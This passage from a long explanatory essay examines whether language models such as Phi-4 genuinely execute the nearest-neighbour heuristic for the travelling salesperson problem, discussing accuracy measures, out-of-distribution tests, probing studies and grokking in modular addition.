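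By the end of training, the model could both reproduce the wrong answers in its training data and add new pairs of numbers almost perfectly. It learned to add first, and by step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled examples, although its training data never contained those sums. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after about step 5,000. Networks that grok memorise first and generalise later, and Du and colleagues do not claim that generalisation always comes first.

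The model continued to compute the correct answers even after memorising wrong ones. Du and colleagues used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer from each layer while the model processed mislabelled sums. One layer before the last, they found the correct digit in about 50% of cases and the memorised digit in about 10%. In the last layer, these figures were close to 0% and 100%. The model had apparently worked out the correct digit and then replaced it with the memorised one.

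In a second experiment, Du and colleagues trained a model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again including some wrong answers in the training data. To answer correctly, the model first has to identify Adam's mentor. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the model's internal activity, the memorised wrong answers became less likely too. The model was therefore using a reasoning step to retrieve answers that the reasoning didn't support, although it could have memorised them without that step.

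For addition, the researchers also found that memorisation had only slightly changed how individual neurons respond. When they restored the activity of the multi-layer perceptrons to what it had been before memorisation, the model reproduced far fewer of the wrong answers, and its accuracy on new sums was 100%.

Finding that Phi-4 had memorised a published tour would therefore not show that it lacks a general way to choose the nearest city. The memorised tour and the general method could even share attention heads and neurons. Recall and calculation would be harder to separate in Phi-4 than in these experiments, because worked examples in textbooks are usually correct, so both would give the same answer. Du and colleagues also studied much smaller models that answer without writing out their steps.

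### Training with and without the heuristic

The most direct way to find out where the primitive comes from would be to train the same model several times on an open corpus, leaving out different text each time. Researchers could remove solved travelling salesperson problems from one version, descriptions and code for nearest neighbour from another, and both from a third. A fourth should omit an equal amount of unrelated text, to check whether losing any data affects performance.

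They would then explain the rule to each model without naming it, and measure how often the model moves to the nearest unvisited city. The results would depend on where the ability comes from:

| Text removed | If the ability depends on solved problems | If it depends on descriptions | If the model builds it from other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems | Fewer correct moves | Little change | Little change |
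| Descriptions and code | Little change | Fewer correct moves | Little change |
| Both | Fewer correct moves | Fewer correct moves | Little change |

Either kind of text might be enough by itself, and then performance would fall only when both are missing. The researchers could also extract a nearest-neighbour vector from each version. If the vector worked equally well without any text about the heuristic, the operation behind it would have to come from more general skills, such as finding the smallest number in a list.

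Adding an unfamiliar method to the training data may be easier than removing every trace of a well-known one. Researchers could invent a rule, such as "always go to the second-closest city", and give it a made-up name. They could train one model on a description of the rule, another on solved examples, and a third on neither, then test whether each could apply the rule to new maps. If the model trained only on the description succeeded, it could not be copying solved examples of the rule.

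Adding text in this way has partial precedents. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training first on data generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, which vary with the kind of data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extends this to larger models, trained on abstract data before language, code or mathematics, and finds that the early training adds something the standard data does not provide. Both studies test whether such data helps a model learn, but neither tests whether an existing ability depends on particular text.

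The experiment would need a model that can solve the problem in at least one of its trained versions. If a model as weak as Pythia failed both with and without the relevant text, we couldn't tell from the comparison where the ability comes from. Training several copies of a model as large as Phi-4 would be expensive. It would be cheaper to start from a partly trained model and vary only the later text. This would work better for an invented rule than for nearest neighbour, since the earlier text may already have included the nearest-neighbour heuristic.

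## What does the missing accuracy measurement leave open?

Lippl and colleagues measured whether the nearest-neighbour vector makes Phi-4 write more nearest-neighbour tours. They did not measure whether it makes the model's final answers better or worse, or how often Phi-4 picks the right city when it looks for the nearest one. How often it picks the right city matters more here, because a general procedure for finding the nearest city should find it reliably.

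### What AlgoTrace measured

The six hallmarks count tours, words and token positions, and most of them don't depend on whether the model's reasoning is correct. For example, the hallmark for computing distances is the position where the first sum of several numbers appears, so "37 + 26 = 65" would count just as much as the correct "37 + 26 = 63".

When Lippl and colleagues gave Phi-4 only the problem and injected a vector from the start, they stopped each response after 500 tokens. They acknowledge this is too short to get a full answer reliably, but consider it long enough to see whether a behaviour occurs. The limit seems reasonable for counting nearest-neighbour tours, but it means these runs can't show how the vector affects the final answer.

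They ran one check on final answers, to test whether the final-answer vector only makes Phi-4 write the marker that opens an answer. They measured how soon the model gave a valid tour in the required format. This happened 62.1% sooner with the vector and 81.5% sooner with the marker alone, and they conclude that the vector induces "genuine algorithmic execution". But all 60 tours of a six-city map are valid, including the longest. At its best setting, the vector also reduced the number of distinct tours by 95.2%, so Phi-4 may have answered sooner because it hardly searched.

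The abstract of the October 2025 version describes measuring the vectors' effect on "reasoning steps and task performance". The final paper's abstract omits this wording, but the conference website's listing still includes it.

Lippl and colleagues did measure correctness on their toy tasks, such as naming the last node of a path, where each question has one right answer. The question "Which unvisited city is nearest?" also has one right answer, unless two cities tie for nearest, so the same design would work for the nearest-neighbour vector. Researchers could give Phi-4 the distances from one city, ask for the closest, and compare its accuracy with and without the vector.

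### Three kinds of accuracy

Accuracy on the travelling salesperson problem can mean at least three things:

- *Step accuracy* is how often the model picks the nearest unvisited city when it is trying to.
- *Tour accuracy* is how often it follows the heuristic through a whole tour without a mistake.
- *Answer accuracy* is how often its final tour is the shortest one.

These can differ even on the six-city map that Lippl and colleagues print. A tour of six cities involves four real choices, since only one city is left for the fifth move. The table shows how four tours would score as attempts to follow the heuristic.

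| Tour | Correct choices | Follows the heuristic | Length | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-5-4-1-3-2-0 | 4 of 4 | Yes | 195 | Yes |
| 0-2-3-1-4-5-0 | 3 of 4 | No | 195 | Yes |
| 1-3-5-4-2-0-1 | 4 of 4 | Yes | 211 | No |
| 0-5-1-3-2-4-0 | 3 of 4 | No | 205 | No |

The second tour is the first in reverse. It has the same length, but it first goes from city 0 to city 2, which is 45 away, when city 5 is only 37 away. Every choice in the third tour is correct, yet it is still longer than the fourth, which contains a mistake. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would accept the second tour and reject the third, although only the third follows the heuristic.

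The share of nearest-neighbour tours is closest to tour accuracy, but it also depends on how often the model attempts the heuristic. Leaving aside tours that match it by accident,

share of nearest-neighbour tours = share of tours that attempt the heuristic × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose Phi-4 attempts the heuristic in 40% of its tours and succeeds half the time, so that 20% of its tours are nearest-neighbour tours. A 56.1% increase would bring this to about 31%. The vector could produce the same change in the hallmark either by raising attempts from 40% to 62%, which would mean it selects a strategy, or by raising the success rate from 50% to 78%, which would mean it helps to execute one.

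Measuring step accuracy would help separate these possibilities, and it may not require new experiments. Lippl and colleagues already use a program to extract the tours from each response, and the same program could compare each move with the distances in the prompt. It should check only moves where the model is looking for the nearest city, for example where the text calls a city "closest". Otherwise it would count deliberate attempts at a different route as errors.

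### From single steps to whole tours

Even a model that usually picks the nearest city may often fail to complete a nearest-neighbour tour. If it makes each choice correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes a tour of n cities without a mistake with probability

pⁿ⁻²

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of producing a complete nearest-neighbour tour is 81% for six cities and 57% for thirteen. So a model could produce fewer nearest-neighbour tours on larger maps even if it carried out each step equally well.

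In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) measured both kinds of reliability. He trained two small models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, to carry out six graph algorithms one action at a time. After each action, a separate program updated the problem's state and returned it to the model. To measure step accuracy, he always gave the model a correct state, even after a mistake. To measure reliability over a whole run, he let the model continue from the results of its own actions.

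The table gives the results for four of the algorithms on 150 test graphs. Breadth-first search visits a graph's points outwards from a starting point, and greedy colouring gives neighbouring points different colours. Prim's algorithm connects all the points with the smallest total edge weight, and Dijkstra's finds the shortest paths from one point to all the others.

| Algorithm | Llama: correct steps | Llama: correct runs | Qwen: correct steps | Qwen: correct runs |
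|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Greedy colouring | 98.8% | 80.0% | 99.2% | 86.0% |
| Prim | 93.9% | 41.3% | 87.7% | 14.7% |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% | 13.3% | 86.7% | 17.3% |

Prim's algorithm is the most similar to nearest neighbour. At each step, it adds the shortest link between the connected part of the graph and a new point, whereas nearest neighbour considers only links from the current city. The Llama model chose the right link 94% of the time, but got the whole network right in only 41% of runs. In the failed runs, it made its first mistake, on average, at step 15 of about 24.

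This gap doesn't show that the model lost track of the algorithm. If mistakes were independent, a step accuracy of 93.9% would give only about 21% correct runs, and the model did better than that. One likely reason is that mistakes cluster in a few difficult graphs. Podstawski makes this point about breadth-first search, where the Qwen model got 3% of steps wrong but completed 95% of runs. He also warns that some decline is expected even if a model copes well with the results of its own mistakes.

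Podstawski's results suggest that nearest neighbour may be fragile over a long tour, because the algorithms that compare numbers were much less reliable than the ones that don't. But Phi-4 is about ten times as large as his models and has to keep track of visited cities in its own text, so his figures may not apply to it. His models also depended on special training for each algorithm. Before this training, they sometimes chose a correct action but never completed a run, with or without written reasoning.

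### Following the heuristic can lower the score

A vector that made Phi-4 follow the nearest-neighbour heuristic perfectly could reduce its answer accuracy. The heuristic always goes to the nearest unvisited city, which can leave long trips for the end. This happens on the six-city map if cities 0 and 2 are 60 apart instead of 45. A model that normally checks every tour would solve this problem, but it would fail if the vector made it stop at the nearest-neighbour tour.

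The loss can be much larger, and the worst-case bound from Rosenkrantz and colleagues grows with the number of cities. Gutin and colleagues note that in experiments, nearest neighbour produces acceptable tours when the distances are between points in ordinary space, but very poor ones when the distances can be arbitrary.

The losses on the benchmark's maps may be far smaller, but answer accuracy counts any tour longer than the shortest as wrong. On the printed map, the heuristic starting from city 4 produces a tour of 201, which is only 3% longer than the shortest but scores the same as the longest tour of 244. One remedy, which Gutin and colleagues also analyse, is to run the heuristic from every city and keep the best result. On this map it would find the shortest tour, because four of the six starting cities lead to it.

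Lippl and colleagues did examine answer accuracy for responses without injection, and found that the models do best when the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 is close to the shortest tour, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. The relationship was weaker when they allowed nearest-neighbour tours from any starting city.

The models' use of the heuristic may not explain all of this relationship, since maps that suit nearest neighbour may also be easy for other methods that favour short legs. The stronger result for city 0 makes a map's general difficulty less likely to be the whole explanation, because that difficulty doesn't depend on where the tour starts.

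The same edit distances could help test what the vector does. If the vector makes Phi-4 rely on the nearest-neighbour heuristic, accuracy should rise on maps where the nearest-neighbour tour is the shortest, and rise less or fall where that tour needs many edits. If the vector mainly makes the model reason for longer, accuracy could rise on both kinds of map. An average over all maps might hide this difference, because gains on some could cancel losses on others.

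### How often models find the shortest tour

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, the source of most of the responses in AlgoTrace, provides a baseline for answer accuracy. Its travelling salesperson benchmark has 800 maps of six to thirteen cities, and its creators found every shortest tour by checking all the possibilities. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate, at 56.4%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 47.7%, DeepSeek R1 at 46.7% and o1 at 45.8%. The best model without special training for long reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 13.4%.

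All nine models in the study struggled with more than ten cities. Beyond about eleven, their token use stopped rising much as the problems became harder, while accuracy kept falling quickly. The models may have carried out individual steps less reliably, or carried them out well but searched too few tours, and answer accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-4o's accuracy on an easier set of maps rose from 42% to 95% when the researchers allowed it many more attempts and counted the best one. On very small maps, we can learn little from such scores about the method a model used, because a program that picked 256 tours of six cities at random would find the shortest one about 99% of the time.

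Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NPG-Muse*, report accuracy separately for small and large maps. They trained two models on three hard graph problems, including the travelling salesperson problem, using maps with at most nine cities. This table shows how often several models found the shortest tour, and how often they gave a valid one:

| Model | Shortest, 4–9 cities | Valid, 4–9 cities | Shortest, 10–20 cities | Valid, 10–20 cities |
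|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.4% | 100% | 2.8% | 99.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 89.4% | 100% | 7.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 19.2% | 62.6% | 1.2% | 58.8% |
| NPG-Muse-7B, after training | 91.2% | 98.6% | 9.4% | 62.0% |

QwQ-32B gave a valid tour for every large map but found the shortest tour for fewer than one in thirteen. So checking that Phi-4's final answer contains a valid tour can't replace measuring the answer's accuracy. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how well current frontier models do.

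### More talk of heuristics after training

Wang and colleagues also looked at how their models' reasoning changed. They first fine-tuned each model on 9,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, then used reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward was 2 points for a shortest tour, up to 0.5 for a valid but longer one, and −1 for an invalid one. A tour of 201 on the six-city map would earn 0.47 points. No part of the reward depended on using a particular heuristic.

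The researchers had another language model count instances of checking, backtracking and explicit heuristics, such as nearest neighbour, in the models' solutions. They report a clear increase in these behaviours after training. Accuracy on small maps also rose sharply, so heuristics may have helped the models find shorter tours.

But the increase could also come from imitating QwQ-32B's writing, or the models could have improved mainly because they checked more tours. The count doesn't depend on whether the models execute the heuristics correctly. The judging model's instructions include "the nearest city is city 2 with a distance of 44" as an example of a heuristic, but no requirement to check that city 2 is the nearest. The results show that a model can mention heuristics more often and become more accurate, but not that it carries out each heuristic step correctly.

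### Does AlgoTrace need to improve accuracy?

Lippl and colleagues wanted to understand how a model solves a problem and what else it might be able to solve, not to raise Phi-4's score. They describe their method as targeting "computational building blocks rather than just behavioral outcomes". Eberle and colleagues similarly present studying how models solve tasks as an alternative to improving them mainly through scale, though they expect it to lead to better training methods eventually.

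The nearest-neighbour vector could identify a real operation and still make the final answers worse, because the operation is part of an imperfect heuristic. A higher score wouldn't show that the operation is real either, since any vector that made Phi-4 search for longer might raise the score.

It is a weaker answer to the missing measurement of step accuracy, because how reliably a model finds the nearest city helps identify the operation. If Phi-4 found it 99% of the time, that would support calling the operation "go to the nearest city". If Phi-4 found it only 70% of the time, and mostly when the difference in distance was large, "go to a city that looks close" would be a better description. Lippl and colleagues hope their approach will help predict when a model's primitives produce correct reasoning and when they lead to mistakes. To make such predictions about nearest neighbour, they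 would need to know how often, and on which maps, Phi-4 picks the wrong city.

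## What do tests outside the training distribution show?

High accuracy on familiar maps wouldn't show that Phi-4 has a general way to find the nearest city, because a rule that works only on such maps could also be accurate. Researchers therefore use out-of-distribution tests, which give models inputs that differ from the training data. To interpret such a test, we need to know how the inputs differ and which explanations that difference would rule out.

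### Naming the change

In the travelling salesperson problem, at least five things can change:

| What changes | Example | What the change could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13 cities instead of six | A method that works only for short tours |
| Labels | Cities 0 and 1 swap numbers | A stored tour |
| Distances | Three-digit distances instead of two-digit ones | A rule that compares only two-digit numbers |
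| Wording | A table of distances instead of sentences | Dependence on the format of the prompt |
| Rule | "Go to the farthest city" | A habit of choosing the nearest city whatever the instructions |

A model can handle one of these changes and fail on another, so saying that it "generalises out of distribution" is too vague. AlgoTrace also involves two distributions: the text that Phi-4 trained on and the solutions from which Lippl and colleagues extracted their vectors. Maps with 13 cities may be absent from those solutions but present in the training text.

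Researchers have to judge whether a map is new to Phi-4, because Microsoft hasn't published a list of the model's training documents, and textbooks and code libraries contain maps of many sizes. Researchers who train a model themselves know what is in its training data, but they can still disagree about how different a test has to be to count as outside the training distribution.

### Swapping two labels

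On the six-city map that Lippl and colleagues print, the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 is also the shortest tour, at 195. We can separate the heuristic from the shortest tour by swapping the labels of cities 0 and 1. The roads stay the same, so the shortest tour is still 195 long, but a model that always starts from city 0 now starts from a different place.

The city now called 0 is 44 from city 1, 36 from city 2, 27 from city 3, 28 from city 4 and 29 from city 5. Nearest neighbour therefore goes to city 3 first, then to 5, 4, 2 and 1. The legs are 27, 31, 26, 38 and 45, and the return is 44, which makes 211. Three ways of solving the problem now lead to three different routes:

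| How the model solves it | Route after the swap | Length |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats the stored answer | 0-5-4-1-3-2-0 | 210 |
| It follows nearest neighbour from city 0 | 0-3-5-4-2-1-0 | 211 |
| It checks every tour | 0-3-2-1-5-4-0 | 195 |

The first two lengths are almost the same, so a researcher should compare the routes. The first tour a model writes is also more informative than its final answer, because Phi-4-Reasoning might first write the tour of length 211 and then improve it to 195.

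We can extend the test to all 720 ways of labelling six cities. Let T(D, s) be the tour that a procedure produces from distances D and starting city s, and let π be a relabelling. If labels don't matter to the procedure and no distances tie, then

T(πD, π(s)) = πT(D, s)

Relabelling the map and its starting city should relabel the tour and change nothing else. If we swap cities 0 and 1 and tell the model to start from city 1, it should write 1-5-4-0-3-2-1, which is the original tour with the new labels. A model biased towards routes in numerical order would fail this test more often for some labellings than for others.

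A program that generates random maps is as likely to produce the swapped map as the original. The test can therefore reveal a stored tour, but a rule that can compare only two-digit numbers would always pass it.

### Changing the rule

Counterfactual tasks keep the familiar form of a problem but change one of its usual rules. For example, in base 9 addition, 5 + 7 = 13. Lippl and colleagues cite *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) as part of the evidence that language models may rely on memorised procedures and fail on such tasks. Such results can quickly become outdated. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task is.

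For the travelling salesperson problem, we could tell the model to go to the farthest unvisited city each time. On the original map, city 5 is a better starting point than city 0, because cities 2 and 3 tie as the farthest from city 0, both 45 away. From city 5, the farthest city is 2, at 42, and the full tour is 5-2-0-3-4-1-5, with a length of 235. The nearest-neighbour rule goes to city 4 first, and its tour is 5-4-1-3-2-0-5, with a length of 195.

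What a model does under the new rule depends on what it has learned:

- With only a *stored answer*, it would write the familiar route regardless of the rule.
- With a *text template*, it would write "the farthest city is" and often name the wrong one.
- With a *narrow rule* for comparing two-digit numbers, it could succeed here but fail with longer numbers.
- With a *general procedure* for comparing distances, it would find the tour of 235, provided it can look for the largest distance as well as the smallest.

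The proviso in the last case limits what we can conclude from a failure. A model could have a general operation that finds the smallest distance on any map, but no way to reverse it. If that model went to city 4 when told to go to the farthest city, we could conclude that it lacks a more flexible operation, such as "choose a city by the stated criterion", but not that it had memorised nearest neighbour. We would also need to check that the model understood the instruction, for example by asking it for the largest of three numbers.

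Researchers could use the same test to find out what the nearest-neighbour vector encodes, by injecting it while Phi-4 follows the farthest-city rule. If Phi-4 went to the nearest city more often, the vector would be specific to nearest neighbour. If it followed the farthest-city rule more accurately, the vector would encode something more general about comparing distances.

### AlgoTrace on larger maps

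Lippl and colleagues repeated their clustering on solutions for nine and thirteen cities. GPT-4o's labels for the clusters still described recognisable steps, and the clusters still separated Phi-4's responses from Phi-4-Reasoning's. At nine cities, a cluster labelled "Selecting nearest unvisited city based on distance" covered at least 3.6% of the tokens in each model's responses. At thirteen cities, a cluster labelled as the nearest-neighbour heuristic covered at least 5.2%. Lippl and colleagues conclude that both models use nearest neighbour more as the number of cities increases.

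This shows that the method can find interpretable clusters on larger maps. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the same internal operation across map sizes, because Lippl and colleagues fitted new clusters for each size. They could instead have kept the cluster centres from the six-city solutions and checked whether nearest-neighbour steps on a 13-city map fell into the old nearest-neighbour cluster.

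The labels also depend on the prompt given to GPT-4o. It described the 5.2% cluster as the nearest-neighbour heuristic when the prompt focused on the surrounding text, but as "Punctuation and separators in routes and distances" when the prompt focused on the tokens themselves. Both descriptions could be right, since the model can choose the next city at a comma in a route, but the cluster may also just follow the layout of the text.

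The 13-city results are also hard to reconcile with the models' tours. Three clusters whose labels mention nearest neighbours or the nearest unvisited city were more common in Phi-4's responses than in Phi-4-Reasoning's. Of all the clusters Phi-4 used more, one of these three distinguished the two models most strongly. But Phi-4-Reasoning's early tours included a nearest-neighbour tour much more often than Phi-4's did, particularly on larger maps.

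One possible reason is that Phi-4's output mentions the heuristic more than it applies it. GPT-4o described the tokens in the cluster that most distinguished Phi-4 as "Traveling Salesman Problem terminology and operations". Another possible reason is that Phi-4 often attempts the heuristic but makes mistakes, so few attempts produce a correct nearest-neighbour tour.

Response length is a third possible explanation. Cluster frequencies are shares of all the tokens in a response. If both models use 300 tokens on a nearest-neighbour tour, those tokens make up 20% of a 1,500-token response but only 5% of a 6,000-token one. A model that keeps revising its first tour will therefore seem to use the heuristic less. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could check whether each stretch of text in a nearest-neighbour cluster belongs to a tour that follows the heuristic.

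Lippl and colleagues don't report injecting the nearest-neighbour vector on these larger maps. That would be a demanding test, because a random thirteen-city tour from city 0 has only about a 1 in 479 million chance of being the nearest-neighbour tour. If a vector extracted from six-city solutions raised the share of nearest-neighbour tours at this size, its effect could not depend on routes of one particular length.

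### New layouts for a trained route solver

Some researchers have trained language models to solve routing problems, so more is known about these models' training data. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 500,000 travelling salesperson maps with solutions from a specialised program. They then used reinforcement learning on at most 3,200 more maps. The maps have 10 to 100 cities, and the model writes a route without writing out any reasoning first.

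They measured the optimality gap, or how much longer a tour is than the shortest one. On the six-city map, a tour of length 211 has a gap of about 8%. They took the best of eight tours for each map and also tested the model on layouts they call out-of-distribution. The average gap was 1.07% on maps like those in training, 1.41% when the cities formed seven clusters, and 1.23% when half the cities were clustered and half were scattered.

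The small increases show that the model doesn't depend on one exact layout. But the "out-of-distribution" layouts may not be far outside the training distribution, because the training maps already included two kinds of clustered layout as well as evenly scattered cities. A model could do well by combining patterns from these. The average gap was larger, at 2.69%, on five standard maps based on real routing problems. These maps had 51 to 76 cities, which is still within the range of sizes that the model trained on.

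The model has evidently learned something better than the nearest-neighbour heuristic and isn't just following it. Jiang and colleagues found that the heuristic had an average gap of 19% on maps with 10 to 30 cities and 26% on maps with 70 to 100, while their model's gaps were 0.14% and 1.34%. Each prompt lists the two nearest neighbours of every city, but a version trained without these lists still had an overall gap of only 1.17%. These results can't show whether the model learned a procedure for improving tours or a large stock of patterns from solved ones.

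### Looking inside models that do and don't generalise

Researchers can investigate why some route solvers work on larger maps by checking whether the same parts of the network carry the same information at each map size. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this for AM, POMO and LEHD, three small neural networks that take the coordinates of the cities and choose one city at a time. They are not language models. LEHD generalises to larger maps much better than the other two.

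Each network represents a city as 128 numbers, called dimensions. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of these numbers. One probe predicted the distance from the current city to a possible next city. Another predicted whether a move belonged to the shortest tour or only looked good because it was short. A large weight suggests that a dimension carries information about the property.

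They compared the weights on 20-city and 100-city maps, using networks trained on 20 cities. In LEHD, the two most important dimensions stayed the same for both properties, while in AM and POMO the leading dimensions changed. On maps with only 21 cities, much closer to the training size, AM and POMO reused their dimensions in a similar way to LEHD. This supports a link between stable representations and generalisation, but with only three networks, other design differences could explain part of it.

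A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Zhang and colleagues also intervened on a version of LEHD trained on 100-city maps:

| Change to LEHD's final 128 dimensions | Average gap with 100 cities |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only dimensions 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Set only dimension 31 to zero | 0.90% |
| Set only dimension 97 to zero | 1.80% |
| Set dimensions 31 and 97 to zero | 60.43% |
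| Set dimensions 98 and 126 to zero | 0.62% |

The same two dimensions were almost sufficient on maps ten times as large. With 1,000 cities, LEHD's gap was 3.17% with all its dimensions and 3.56% with only these two. Neither is indispensable, since removing one did little damage, and dimensions 32 and 97 worked nearly as well as 31 and 97. But together they clearly carry information that LEHD needs to choose a city.

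This is stronger evidence of a reusable internal operation than good tours on large maps alone would be. In a similar experiment on Phi-4, researchers would look for activity that separates the nearest city from the others on six-city maps, then remove that activity on both six-city and 13-city maps. If Phi-4 began to pick wrong cities at both sizes, it would probably be using the same internal mechanism for both.

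### Harder problems of the same kind

A problem can become harder without becoming less familiar. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used 3-SAT to separate a problem's difficulty from its size. They generated random formulas with up to ten variables and varied

α = number of clauses / number of variables

When α is low, there are few clauses to satisfy, so a solution nearly always exists and is easy to find. When α is high, the clauses usually contradict each other. The hardest formulas lie in between, near α = 4.27, where about half have a solution. With ten variables, this means about 43 clauses. A standard solver also takes longest there.

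Hazra and colleagues gave each model the formulas as menu puzzles. The model had to choose dishes so that every guest got one they liked or avoided one they disliked, or report that no such menu exists. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10% in the hard region and recovered beyond it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better in the hard region than the other four did in the easy regions.

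The other models also did better when a formula had many solutions, while R1's accuracy stayed about the same. Having more solutions makes guessing easier. Ten variables allow 1,024 combinations, so a random guess succeeds 25% of the time if 256 of them work, but only 0.4% of the time if four do. Hazra and colleagues conclude that the other models depend on statistical shortcuts and that R1 shows signs of having learned to reason. R1's traces support this with something like a search through possible assignments, including backtracking, though R1 still often failed to find a solution in the hard region.

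Besides shortcuts, ending the search too early could explain the other models' failures. Checking all 1,024 combinations against 43 clauses could take about 44,000 checks. A model that could search correctly but stopped after a few thousand tokens would also do worst where the search is longest. The results in the hard region therefore show the limits of what these models did in their responses, but don't show that they lacked the individual steps.

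### Original problems with a named algorithm

New problems reduce the chance that a model can recall an answer. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 3,000 original problems covering 27 algorithms, all written by experienced competitive programmers. Each problem is meant to require just one algorithm, and the researchers checked for overlap with existing online collections. The prompt tells the model which algorithm to use, so a failure is less likely to mean that the model chose the wrong method.

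The table shows how three leading models performed. Dynamic programming, the main example of a globally optimised method, solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones.

| Type of algorithm | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised, such as recursion | 92% | 89% | 77% |
| Locally optimised, average | 69% | 63% | 71% |
| Greedy problems within that group | 51% | 54% | 56% |
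| Globally optimised, such as dynamic programming | 49% | 43% | 48% |
| Guided search, such as A* | 49% | 30% | 39% |

The greedy result is the most relevant to nearest neighbour, which is greedy because it takes the best-looking step each time. But a model told to "use a greedy algorithm" still has to work out which step counts as best, whereas "go to the nearest unvisited city" specifies the step. A score of about 50% on greedy problems therefore doesn't mean that a model would carry out nearest neighbour correctly half the time.

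Sun and colleagues also found that models often set up a correct algorithm and then abandoned it. In one example, a model defines a suitable table for dynamic programming, begins to fill it in, and then writes "Wait, maybe there is a better solution". Such a model has some knowledge of the procedure, even though it doesn't complete it. They blame reinforcement learning that rewards solved problems without teaching the ideas behind the algorithms. They didn't train a model the way they recommend, so this explanation is untested.

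The benchmark doesn't include matched familiar problems, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from novelty. Dynamic programming problems may simply be harder than recursion problems. Sun and colleagues also limited each response to about 32,000 tokens, which may have cut some correct attempts short. An original problem can still follow a common pattern with a new story, so a correct answer doesn't rule out that the model relied on a learned pattern.

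### Two mistakes in interpreting the results

Failure on larger problems does not show that a model only memorised the smaller ones, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do before writing the next token. Some tasks, such as deciding whether two points in a large graph are connected, can exceed this limit. Writing out its reasoning gives a model more steps, but the length of a response is also limited.

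Nearest neighbour shows how quickly the work grows. To follow the heuristic on a map of n cities, a model has to consider

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

distances. That is 15 for six cities, 78 for thirteen and 4,950 for a hundred. If the model wrote out every distance at ten tokens each, it would need about 780 tokens for thirteen cities but 49,500 for a hundred. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it would fail on the largest map even if it never made a mistake.

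Success on new problems does not prove that a model has learned a general procedure. A model that had only memorised comparisons of two-digit numbers could pass hundreds of tests with new sizes, labels and layouts, and fail only when the distances had three digits. More training data can also widen the range of memorised patterns, so a test that revealed memorisation in an older model may not reveal it in a newer one.

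A better test changes the feature that a suspected pattern depends on while keeping the amount of work the same. For example, researchers could give Phi-4 a 13-city map on which it has already visited seven cities besides the current one, leaving five to compare, as at the start of a six-city map. They could then ask only for the next city, and vary the labels, the number of digits and the format of the distances one at a time. If accuracy fell only when the distances had three digits, neither the length of the tour nor the number of comparisons could explain the failure.

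## When has a transformer been shown to run an algorithm, and when a set of rules of thumb?

Tests on new inputs can't fully distinguish a general procedure from a large enough set of memorised patterns, but examining a model's internal computations sometimes can. For a few tasks, researchers have worked out what a transformer computes between input and answer. In the best cases, they can replace parts of the network with formulas and still get the right output. These cases are a standard for judging the evidence about nearest neighbour.

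### Addition by rotation

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly began to get nearly all the others right too.

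The network had learned to add angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

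Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With only k = 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much. The network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies in the network's weights and checked that the network depends on them. They replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. The network's error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, but fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so everything else in the scores was apparently noise.

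They also tracked the network during training. It memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes and built the rotation method over the next 8,000, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers. A model can therefore contain much of a general procedure while failing tests on new inputs. This procedure is general only for numbers up to 112, because the network cannot represent larger ones.

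### A second algorithm for the same sums

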